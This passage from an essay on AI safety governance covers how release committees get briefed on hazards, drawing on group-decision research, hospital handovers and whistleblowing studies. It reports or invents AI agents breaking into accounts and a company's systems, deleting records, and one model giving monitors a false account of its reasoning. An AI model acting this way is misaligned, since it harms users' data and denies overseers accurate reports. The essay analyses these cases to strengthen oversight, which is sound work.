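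The fear of leaks also affects what people write down. In 2017, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to examine the debt scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had probably told PwC not to deliver its final report, for fear that it would become public and damage the department's reputation. Yet the minister had already received essentially the same findings in a presentation that cabinet rules kept confidential. If a committee leaks, specialists may soon tell it things only by phone rather than in writing.

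Another reason lawyers want short distribution lists is to protect legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court. The company can lose that privilege by sharing the communications too widely. A memo on whether the agent's password use breaks a customer contract could then become evidence for the customer.

Time also limits what committee members can review themselves. Members of the Australian cabinet committee met in sessions of four to six hours for several weeks before the budget, while parliament was sitting. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers have to rely on departments to examine the details. An AI committee that reviewed every test would neglect its own work and do its specialists' work badly.

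These are good reasons to restrict some documents, but they rarely justify keeping a member ignorant of a hazard. Knowing that a model helps people grow a pathogen doesn't enable a committee member to grow one. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects conversations with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the company may withhold the memo but gains little from hiding that the agent deletes records. Lack of time is a reason to send everyone a shorter paper. Dividing the work is sensible only if someone who has seen the details can tell the others when the summary is wrong.

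Secrecy also helps people who have something to hide. The official who probably stopped PwC's report was protecting a reputation, but could have cited confidentiality as the reason. The Royal Commission wanted cabinet documents to stay secret only where the government could identify a public interest in secrecy, not just because they were labelled cabinet documents. Similarly, a company could require a written reason for restricting any document, from someone whose work the document does not criticise.

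### Sharing the consequence but not the method

A company could tell all members what might happen and how likely it is, and show the method to only a few. This works well for the water company example in the first section, where every member might read: "An outsider can get the model to explain how to break into a water company. This worked in 30 of 100 attempts. It takes an hour and no special skill, and our filter does not stop it." The wording of the request would stay in a restricted file.

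The sentence about time and skill is essential because members who can't see the method need to know how hard it is to use. A 30% success rate is more worrying if a teenager could carry out the attack after school than if it takes a month and an engineering degree.

Robodebt is a warning about the same arrangement. The cabinet committee learned that the scheme would save more than A$1 billion and was assured that it needed no new law. The proposal left out the method, which was what made the scheme unlawful. OpenAI's message board would have been almost as easy to miss in a summary of this kind, because in June 2026 it had done no known harm and only the method was worrying.

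A company should therefore share the method by default and restrict it only when knowing it would help someone cause harm. Instructions for attacks meet that test. Income averaging plainly didn't, and neither does the agent's tendency to pick up passwords from shared folders.

When the company restricts a method, at least two voting members with no stake in the launch should read the full file and tell the others in writing whether the summary is fair. If each reader has an even chance of noticing a misleading summary, the chance that at least one notices is 75% with two readers and 88% with three. These figures assume independent judgments, so the members should read the file separately and not after the same presentation by the safety team.

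The remaining members need to know that the company has withheld something. The briefing can include a line such as "Method restricted because it would help an attacker; the general counsel and the head of security have read it." Any member can then ask to see the file. If the chair refuses, the minutes should record the request and the reason, and the member can still vote against the release.

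## What happens in the meeting, and how to check that members have understood

Committee members come to a meeting knowing different things, because they do different jobs and talk to different colleagues. Suppose the seven members at the invented company are about to vote on releasing the agent. All seven know three reasons to release it now: a large customer is waiting, a competitor launches next month, and trial users liked it. Four members also each know one reason to wait. The head of security knows that customers often keep passwords in shared folders. The general counsel knows that the company must pay for lost records. The head of support knows that many customers back up their files only once a week, and the head of engineering knows that the login filter broke twice in April.

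Each member knows at most one reason to wait and would probably vote for release, though together they know four. Counting reasons is crude, since one serious hazard can outweigh ten advantages, but these four also make each other worse. An agent that finds passwords easily and is behind an unreliable filter could delete records that the customer can't restore, and the company would have to pay for the loss.

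Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a decision in which a group can identify the best choice only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Release decisions can easily be hidden profiles, because everyone hears about the launch date and the expected revenue, while often only one specialist knows about a hazard at first.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves the problem. They asked 228 psychology students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Each candidate was described by 16 facts, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory rules. Candidate A had eight good facts, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, so the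 "best" candidate was the one with the most qualities students wanted.

In 18 groups, every member read everything. In another 21, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each member had a different pair, so the group as a whole had all eight. Each member also read all four of B's good points but only one of its four bad ones. In the last 18 groups, the researchers hid A's good points in the same way but made two members lean towards B and two towards C, hoping that disagreement would make the members compare facts.

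| What members read | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Split facts, everyone leaning towards B | 25% | 24% |
| Split facts, half leaning towards B and half towards C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions students arrived with. In the groups leaning towards B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Afterwards students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. Only seven of the groups whose facts were split among members chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who already preferred A.

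Students may not care much about a fictional election, but *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid participants and gave them all the same goal, and most groups still chose the inferior option. On a real committee, the head of product may want the launch more than the head of security does, so members have less reason to share awkward facts than these participants had.

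### Experienced board members did no better

In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, most of whom supervised other managers. Groups of three had to choose a manager from three candidates. In a trial run, eight board members saw all the facts and, working alone, each picked the best candidate. When the researchers split the facts among the members of each group, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) picked the best candidate.

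In 35 of those groups, at least two members preferred the same candidate beforehand, and 29 of the 35 chose that candidate. The groups were fairly confident in their decisions, but the more confident groups were no more likely to be right. A chair therefore can't judge from a committee's confidence whether its members have shared what they know.

The task was harder than a real meeting in some ways, because the researchers took the fact sheets away before the discussion and the whole exercise lasted half an hour. A governance committee can keep its papers open, telephone a tester or postpone the vote. These experiments also use decisions in which the facts everybody knows mislead people, and they can't show how often real committees face such decisions. When the facts everybody knows point to the right choice, neglecting the others does little damage.

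### How much pooling matters

A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites its main result, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts.

*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the meta-analysis, the share of unshared facts that a group brought up correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision. The share of discussion spent on those facts correlated at only 0.25. Squaring these figures gives about 31% and 6% of the variation in quality. It therefore seems more important for each fact to come up than for the group to discuss it at length. Correlations can't prove this, since able groups may both share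 more of their facts and decide better. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected how well groups of three chose between two professors.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, covers only nine studies, all by the same team and mainly about individuals, so it hardly changes what is known about groups.

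Mentioning a fact isn't always enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. These people hardly ever found the best candidate either, although they faced no group pressure. People tend to give more weight to facts that support what they already prefer. A committee member who has decided to release the agent may hear about the weekly backups and think that weekly is quite often.

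### Why facts that everyone knows come up more often

Stasser and Titus explained part of their result by sampling. Members mention only some of what they know, so a fact that many people know is more likely to come up. If n members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the fact comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

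With p = 0.3, a fact that one member knows comes up in 30% of meetings, a fact that two know in 51%, and a fact that seven know in 92%. At the invented company, members would hear an average of 2.8 of the three reasons to release the agent but only 1.2 of the four reasons to wait. All four reasons to wait would come up in fewer than one meeting in 100 (0.3⁴).

Adding members doesn't help unless they know about the hazard. If a committee grows from three members to seven, the chance that a fact everyone knows will come up rises from 66% to 92%, but the chance for a fact that only one member knows stays at 30%. In experiments, too, larger groups spend more of their discussion on shared facts and don't necessarily bring up more of the facts that only some members know.

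The formula gives every fact a member knows the same chance of being mentioned, whereas people prefer to mention facts that support their own choice, which Stasser and Titus treated as a second bias. It also covers only the first mention of a fact. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, members also repeat shared arguments more often, and repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is. The formula leaves out status too, although a remark by the chief executive usually gets more attention than the same remark by a junior engineer. Members aren't independent either, because one person's comment about passwords may remind another about backups. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, but a fact known to one member is less likely to come up than a shared one at any value of p between 0 and 1.

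### Sending everyone the facts, and asking who knows more

The most direct remedy is to give all members the important facts before they meet, which removes the hidden profile. The best evidence for it is the student experiment, in which 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were divided among them (24% and 12% in the two divided conditions). However, those students read only 48 short facts, under supervision, and Stasser and Titus suspected that even this was too much to remember. Committee members usually have far more to read, so the remedy depends on a short written briefing.

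Reading ahead also gives members time to make up their minds before they meet. Reimer, Reimer and Hinsz (2010), whose work Nicholson and colleagues summarise, found that groups which first learned about the options together did better than groups whose members had already formed and stated a preference. Members still need to know about hazards before the meeting so that they have time to ask questions, but the secretary can send out the facts without asking them how they intend to vote.

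The secretary can instead ask each member for one thing about the hazard that colleagues may not know. People who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know, according to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the research. The question might have brought up the weekly backups, which the head of support may never have thought of as a safety matter.

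The chair can also start by saying who knows about which subject. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the few measures that improved both information sharing and the decision, based on a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum. In the formula, naming the experts raises p for the only person who knows a fact. If a direct question raised p from 0.3 to 0.9, the committee would hear on average 3.6 of the four reasons to wait. But a chair can only ask about subjects that someone has thought of, and the other members may stop thinking about passwords once they know those are the security head's job.

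The evidence is mixed on whether groups share and use information better when their members know each other. Members who have worked together for years should know more about who knows what. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that when members held different clues, groups with at least two acquaintances were better at identifying a murder suspect than groups of strangers. But Coffeng and colleagues cite other work that linked familiarity to less information sharing.

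### Holding back opinions

Many groups begin by going round the table and asking what everyone thinks. Nicholson and colleagues examined recordings of 17 student groups and found that 14 began this way. Starting with preferences makes a group less likely to find the best option. In experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), 40% of groups that exchanged facts first found the best option, against 7% of groups that exchanged preferences first. In a version with fictitious colleagues, 61% of people solved the problem when they did not know the others' preferences, and only 28% when they did.

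This is also the main argument for having the chair speak last. The evidence is indirect, because Nicholson's student groups had no leader, and Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested the order of facts and preferences rather than the influence of a boss. Committee members probably have more reason to agree with a chair who controls their budget than students have to agree with each other. The chair should still share facts early, since they may be the only person who knows that the customer would accept a delay.

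Telling people to keep their opinions to themselves may not be enough. In some of Coffeng's groups, each board member had to present one candidate's good and bad points without saying whom they preferred. Other groups filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups that used either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. Those numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. However, members who used a procedure felt they had weighed the options more thoroughly.

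Having members write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's protects unpopular opinions. This matters because a group seldom chooses an option that nobody supported at the start. Of the six Dutch groups that abandoned their majority's favourite, four chose the option preferred by the one member who had disagreed.

But people who have written down a vote may defend it. Adding up votes also doesn't pool the evidence behind them, as an example in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows. Three jurors all know the same two facts that suggest guilt, and each also knows a different fact that suggests innocence. Each juror votes guilty because they know two facts for guilt and only one for innocence, but together the jurors know three facts for innocence and two for guilt. So it is better for members to write down facts and worries before the discussion,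 and to write down a vote with a reason after it.

### Arguing against the plan

Some committees appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the proposal whatever their own view. Nicholson and colleagues report that Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues consider the evidence for better decisions too weak because it came from a subset of 25 groups. In another experiment, each member argued for a different candidate. Members brought up more facts that not everyone already knew, but their decisions were no better.

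Real dissenters have a better record than appointed critics. Brodbeck and colleagues found in 2002 that groups with a dissenting minority exchanged more information and made better decisions. A company that has a dissenting specialist should invite that person to the meeting rather than ask the general counsel to play the critic. The lead tester, who would rather wait, can answer questions about shared folders, while an appointed critic would have to guess.

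Another method is the premortem, in which members imagine that their decision has already failed and explain why. At the invented company, the chair might say, "It is next March, and the agent has wiped a customer's payroll records. How did it happen?" The question gives members a reason to mention problems without opposing the launch.

Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of the premortem on students choosing a university president. In the first study, 25 of 56 groups initially chose a wrong candidate, and 11 of these switched to the right one after imagining a failure. But 18 of the 31 groups that had been right switched to a wrong candidate, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24.

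The second study used a harder task and a comparison group. Among groups that were wrong at first, ten of the 33 that did the exercise corrected themselves, compared with none of the 26 that did a word puzzle instead. This is encouraging, but the analysis left out the groups that were right at first, so it can't show how many of them the exercise led to a wrong decision. The puzzle groups also had no extra time to discuss the candidates, which may explain part of the difference.

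The first study's result isn't surprising, since members who spend ten minutes imagining how one option fails will probably like that option less. A committee should therefore imagine the failure of every option, including delay. If members imagine that they waited until May and it went badly, someone might mention that customers would switch to a competitor's agent with no login filter.

These practices partly conflict, so the order matters. A half-hour discussion of the agent could go like this.

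| Time | What happens (invented) |
|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Everyone gets the briefing and sends the secretary one fact that others may not know |
| First 8 minutes | The lead tester explains the hazard, and a member says it back |
| Next 10 minutes | The chair reads out the facts members sent in and asks each person about their own area. Nobody says how they would vote |
| Next 6 minutes | Members imagine that each of the three options has failed |
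| Last 6 minutes | Members write down a vote and a reason, and discuss the differences. The chair speaks last, and the committee votes |

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but the full sequence is a proposal. Half an hour is too long to spend on most hazards, so the committee should reserve it for those that get a full briefing.

### Saying the hazard back

In one of Nicholson's groups, a student discovered halfway through that her colleagues had different fact sheets, and admitted, "I've just been pretending I can see this stuff!" She and another student had gone along each time someone mentioned a fact that wasn't on their sheets. Committee members who nod at "residual risk after mitigation" may be pretending too, and the specialist can't tell whether they are.

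People tend to overestimate how well they have explained something. *Teach-back*, a review of health research, cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could recall it correctly. Asking "Is that clear?" doesn't reveal misunderstandings, because saying yes is easier than admitting confusion.

Restatement is a better check. The listener says the message back, and the speaker corrects any mistakes. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* notes that pilots and air traffic controllers have done this for decades. Pilots repeat the message because they mostly need to get a number or an instruction exactly right, but patients need to understand what the message means for them, so doctors use a version called teach-back. The doctor explains something, asks the patient to say what they understood,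 clears up mistakes and asks again. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that doctors first explain that the purpose is to check the communication, which may make patients feel less embarrassed.

A committee needs its members to explain hazards in their own words, because someone can repeat a figure and still misunderstand it. Suppose the tester explains that the agent enters other people's accounts in 0.02% of tasks, even with the filter on. The general counsel might restate this as, "So there's a 0.02% chance that this ever happens to us." The tester can then answer that it would happen about 200 times a month. If the counsel now says, "So we should expect it every day, and some customers will lose records," that understanding is accurate enough to vote on.

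The chair can make this less awkward by going first and by saying that the exercise tests the briefing rather than the member. A wrong answer is useful because other members may have misunderstood in the same way. But a correct answer shows only that one person understood. If three of the seven members have misunderstood and the chair picks one member at random, the chair will discover the problem only 43% of the time. Always picking the most technical member would make the chair even less likely to discover it.

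### Evidence from hospital handovers

The best-known evidence for restatement comes from I-PASS, a programme for doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what to do if something goes wrong. The arriving doctor then restates the main points (the last S in the name stands for "synthesis by receiver").

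*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes a trial of the programme on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the hospitals introduced I-PASS and for six months afterwards, at the same time of year.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
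| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, so it is less likely that the later patients were simply easier to treat. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

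These results don't show what restatement achieved on its own. I-PASS also included a standard written form, a two-hour workshop, role-play, and senior doctors who watched handovers and commented on them. Any of these could account for much of the improvement. The study also had no control hospitals, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and without the hospital that improved most, the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

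Later studies show weaker effects on outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that surgeons' handovers were still better after 18 months, but outcomes such as readmissions had not changed significantly. The evidence that teach-back improves outcomes is also mixed. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports large falls in readmissions where hospitals combined teach-back with other changes to patient discharge, and less consistent results elsewhere. In one study, patients who answered correctly in hospital were no less likely to return within 30 days.

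A hospital handover also differs from a committee meeting. It usually involves two doctors with similar training who do it every day, and the one who takes over has to treat the patient within hours, so an error may show by morning. A general counsel hears about an unfamiliar technology perhaps once a month, along with six other people, and may never find out about a misunderstanding. Restatement might help a committee more than it helps doctors, because there are more misunderstandings to catch. It might also help less, because members get little practice at it.

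This check can catch a misunderstanding and takes about a minute per hazard, but it may not change how members vote. For example, a head of product may correctly explain that the agent will break into 200 accounts a month and still want to launch on Monday.

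## Why specialists stay silent or are not heeded

A committee can discuss a hazard only if a specialist is willing to mention it. Many people dislike giving bad news, and some expect to suffer for it or doubt that anyone will act on it. Even when a specialist speaks up, the people in charge may understand the warning and carry on anyway.

### The reluctance to give bad news

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Rosen and Tesser (1970) named people's tendency to keep mum about bad news the "MUM effect". They had students tell another student about a phone call with news from home. Students who knew the news was good tended to say so, while those who knew it was bad were more likely to mention only the call and let the experimenter explain the rest.

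The students had not caused the bad news and had little to fear from a stranger. A tester who reports a hazard to the head of product has more at stake, but also has a duty to report it, which the students did not. The experiment therefore shows that people are reluctant to pass on bad news, but not how reluctant they are at work. Testers can also send half-messages like the students'. For example, a tester who found that the agent deletes customers' records might write only "some interesting edge cases in the March runs, happy to chat", which is technically a report but doesn't state the hazard.

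In a later experiment, reported in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (Bond and Anderson, 1987), participants told test-takers their results. They hesitated before announcing a failure only when the test-taker could see them. They may have wanted to look reluctant so that they wouldn't seem heartless. If so, a tester may find it easier to write a bad result in a register than to announce it in person to the people who built the model.

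### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 34 of them (85%) remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which about 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some worried about damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion.

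The 85% includes anyone who had stayed silent even once in their career, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The sample was also small, and the researchers did not ask specifically about safety. People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. This matters for hazards because a tester who reports that the login filter misses one bad run in ten is also criticising the engineer who built it.

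Silence can make sense for an employee even when it is expensive for the company. Suppose a tester thinks the agent has a 10% chance of causing a £20 million loss, and that a warning has a 20% chance of preventing that loss. The warning is worth £400,000 to the company (£20 million × 0.1 × 0.2). The tester gets none of this money but may annoy the person who decides on promotions. If the last three warnings went unanswered, the tester might lower the 20% to 2%. The warning would then seem worth only £40,000, and the tester would have even less reason to send it.

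### Psychological safety and its critics

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, studies psychological safety, the belief shared by members of a team that nobody will punish or humiliate them for speaking up. She came to the subject through a 1996 study of eight hospital units, where she was surprised to find that those with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who visited the units without knowing the error rates, also found the better-led ones more open.

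The study covered only eight units, but it is a useful warning for anyone who reads a risk register. A team that lists 60 open hazards may be more honest than a team that lists six. If a committee praises the shorter list, the team with the longer one may learn to report less.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer discussed errors and asked for help more often, and they performed better. But surveys like this can't show whether feeling safe improved performance, since people may feel safer because their team is doing well.

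Researchers have also found drawbacks to psychological safety. *Thick as Thieves* (Pearsall and Ellis, 2011) found that student teams were more likely to cheat if they felt psychologically safe and their members tended to judge actions by their results. *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) found that very high levels of it were associated with worse performance in routine jobs, though less so where the whole team was accountable for its work. These findings suggest that psychological safety is not good for everything, but they are weak evidence against encouraging testers to report hazards, because finding unexpected faults is not routine work.

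Researchers usually measure psychological safety within a team, but testers who are frank with each other may still say nothing to an executive three levels up. Feeling safe also won't help if the executive hears the warning and does nothing.

### Two e-mails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September 2026. The two employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

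OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report, according to the summary in The Straits Times. This general answer does not explain what the executives did about these two e-mails.

In this case, better briefing alone would not have helped, because the executives received the warning and did not act on it. People who knew the tests had written to them directly. The executives understood the warning well enough to reply, but their reply, as the newspaper describes it, was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough.

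The executives may look worse in hindsight than they did at the time, because they probably received other warnings that came to nothing. Nobody has published how many. More monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, since staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. It is also not public whether the executives passed the e-mails to the Safety Advisory Group or the board. If they did not, the people who most wanted to keep to the schedule alone decided what to do about the warning.

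Other employees described a similar experience. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their work.

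If the five people's account is right, the directors heard about these problems too. But the account gives the employees' impression of those conversations, and the board may have asked for changes that the employees never saw. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls.

According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the break-in. A transfer that large would have delayed other projects at any time, so managers under pressure to release models might have put it off. The move also suggests that competing priorities had been a bigger obstacle than a lack of information.

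### Three dismissals and a letter

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

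A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups oversee safety at OpenAI. They write that staff used to be able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, but that the way OpenAI handled and discussed the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if behaviour that was normal in September can get someone fired in October, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

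OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissals. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not make the specific violations public.

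The three have each responded to what they believe they are accused of. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's e-mail. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

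Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard it is to monitor the model Astra.

OpenAI dismissed the three and says the reason was their handling of sensitive information. It is not established whether this was the real reason or the whole reason. OpenAI could be right about the violations, and the three could also be right that the dismissals frightened their colleagues. A tester who doesn't know what the violations were may decide it is safest not to talk to outside auditors at all.

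The evidence that staff are afraid comes from three former employees who have a reason to criticise the company. The same three mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many had been willing to put their names to a concern about the speed of AI development. There is no public count of the concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals.

OpenAI also has good reasons for strict rules on information. In October, US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The clear statement requested in the letter, on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, is probably the best way to reconcile secrecy with open discussion. The statement could list what a specialist may tell an auditor without asking, what needs approval, and who gives that approval within a day.

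### Are executives out of touch?

Employees of several leading AI companies feel that their executives have lost touch with the severity of the safety risks, and some fear that executives will choose profits over safety, according to the November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of those employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely.

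The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many made the remark about executives. People worried enough to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues.

The executives also sound concerned in their public statements. OpenAI's Sam Altman has drawn attention to his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about the need to pace it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

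Public statements like these show that an executive takes the general danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, but the same executive may not know about a particular hazard. For example, they may not have read the report of last week's test, in which the newest model gave monitors a false account of its reasoning.

The executives may also know everything the employees know and disagree about what to do. Employees disagree among themselves, too. Some of Mills's sources think the control problems are fixable, while others would stop training new models altogether. A company could check whether its executives lack information by asking each one to describe, without notes, the worst finding of the past month and what the testers recommended. If they can, more briefings won't settle the disagreement.

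### Anonymous and confidential channels

An anonymous channel lets employees report a hazard without giving their names. It should help those who fear being seen as troublemakers, and California law requires the largest AI developers to have one. Bond and Anderson's experiment gives it some indirect support, since people hesitated less when the listener could not see them.

The best evidence from companies concerns internal reporting systems in general. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed records from a firm that runs hotlines for many US companies. Companies whose employees made more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble.

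Anonymous reporting works poorly in a small team. If only three people tested the agent on shared folders, the head of product has at least a one in three chance of guessing who complained. Unless the system allows replies, nobody can ask an anonymous tester about the test conditions. A confidential channel, in which one trusted person outside the product team knows the tester's name, makes follow-up questions possible and gives the tester some protection from being identified.

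Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report mistakes and dangers to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA's staff can phone the reporter for details before they remove the reporter's name. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976, so people clearly trust it. It is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented, because air travel became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

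None of this would have changed the outcome for the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives, because they were willing to give their names and they got an answer.

### Written answers and recorded dissent

A duty to answer in writing is more promising for warnings that people ignore. The person responsible for the hazard would have to tell the specialist, within perhaps ten working days, whether they accept the finding, what they will do about it and what would change their mind. A reply such as "Testing has to move quickly" would not be enough, because it doesn't address the finding. The committee should receive both the warning and the answer, so that an executive can't reject the warning privately.

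At the invented company, the head of product might write: "I accept that the agent enters other people's accounts. We will release it with deletion switched off, and I will withdraw it if the trial points to more than 500 events a month." The tester may still disagree but knows that someone has considered the warning. Forty such answers a year, at two hours each, would take 80 hours, which is little time for a company that trains AI models.

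There is little evidence for this remedy. It follows from Milliken and colleagues' finding that many people stay silent because they expect speaking up to change nothing, but the researchers did not test whether a guaranteed answer changes that expectation. Since the 1970s, the US State Department has required senior officials to reply to messages that diplomats send through its Dissent Channel. In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read and answered the message. Kabul fell about a month later, amid a chaotic evacuation. A duty to answer can make leaders consider a warning, but it can't ensure that they act in time.

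Recorded dissent puts a specialist's objection into the document that the decision-makers sign. In June 2006, three years after the loss of Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both wrote on the launch paperwork for the shuttle Discovery that they opposed the flight, because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons but decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely. The two had not appealed his decision because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

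The safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, any more than six safe flights under waivers before Challenger proved that the booster seals were safe. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew who objected and why. Research on groups also gives some support, since groups with real dissenters tend to exchange more information. The danger is that objections become routine. If every paper includes two, members may stop reading them, and specialists may object mainly to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

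### Protection and rewards

Fear of punishment is often reasonable. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These employees had exposed their employers publicly, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to a tester who reports a hazard to a manager. But the risk of such treatment might make a tester hesitate to go further when the manager does nothing.

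Most companies already forbid retaliation, but it is hard to prove because an employer can usually point to another reason for a dismissal, and that reason may be genuine. As a safeguard, someone independent, such as a director or an outside lawyer, could review the dismissal of any specialist who has raised a serious hazard in the past year. The company could still cut off that person's access to its systems at once. Such a review, with its conclusion shared with staff, might have settled some of the argument at OpenAI, whichever side it favoured. No good study seems to exist on whether such reviews make people more willing to speak.

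A milder form of protection is to promise in advance not to punish honest mistakes. US aviation authorities generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA's system within ten days. An AI company could do the same for an engineer who admits to accidentally switching off a monitor. The promise should not cover deliberate violations, or people could avoid punishment for them by confessing.

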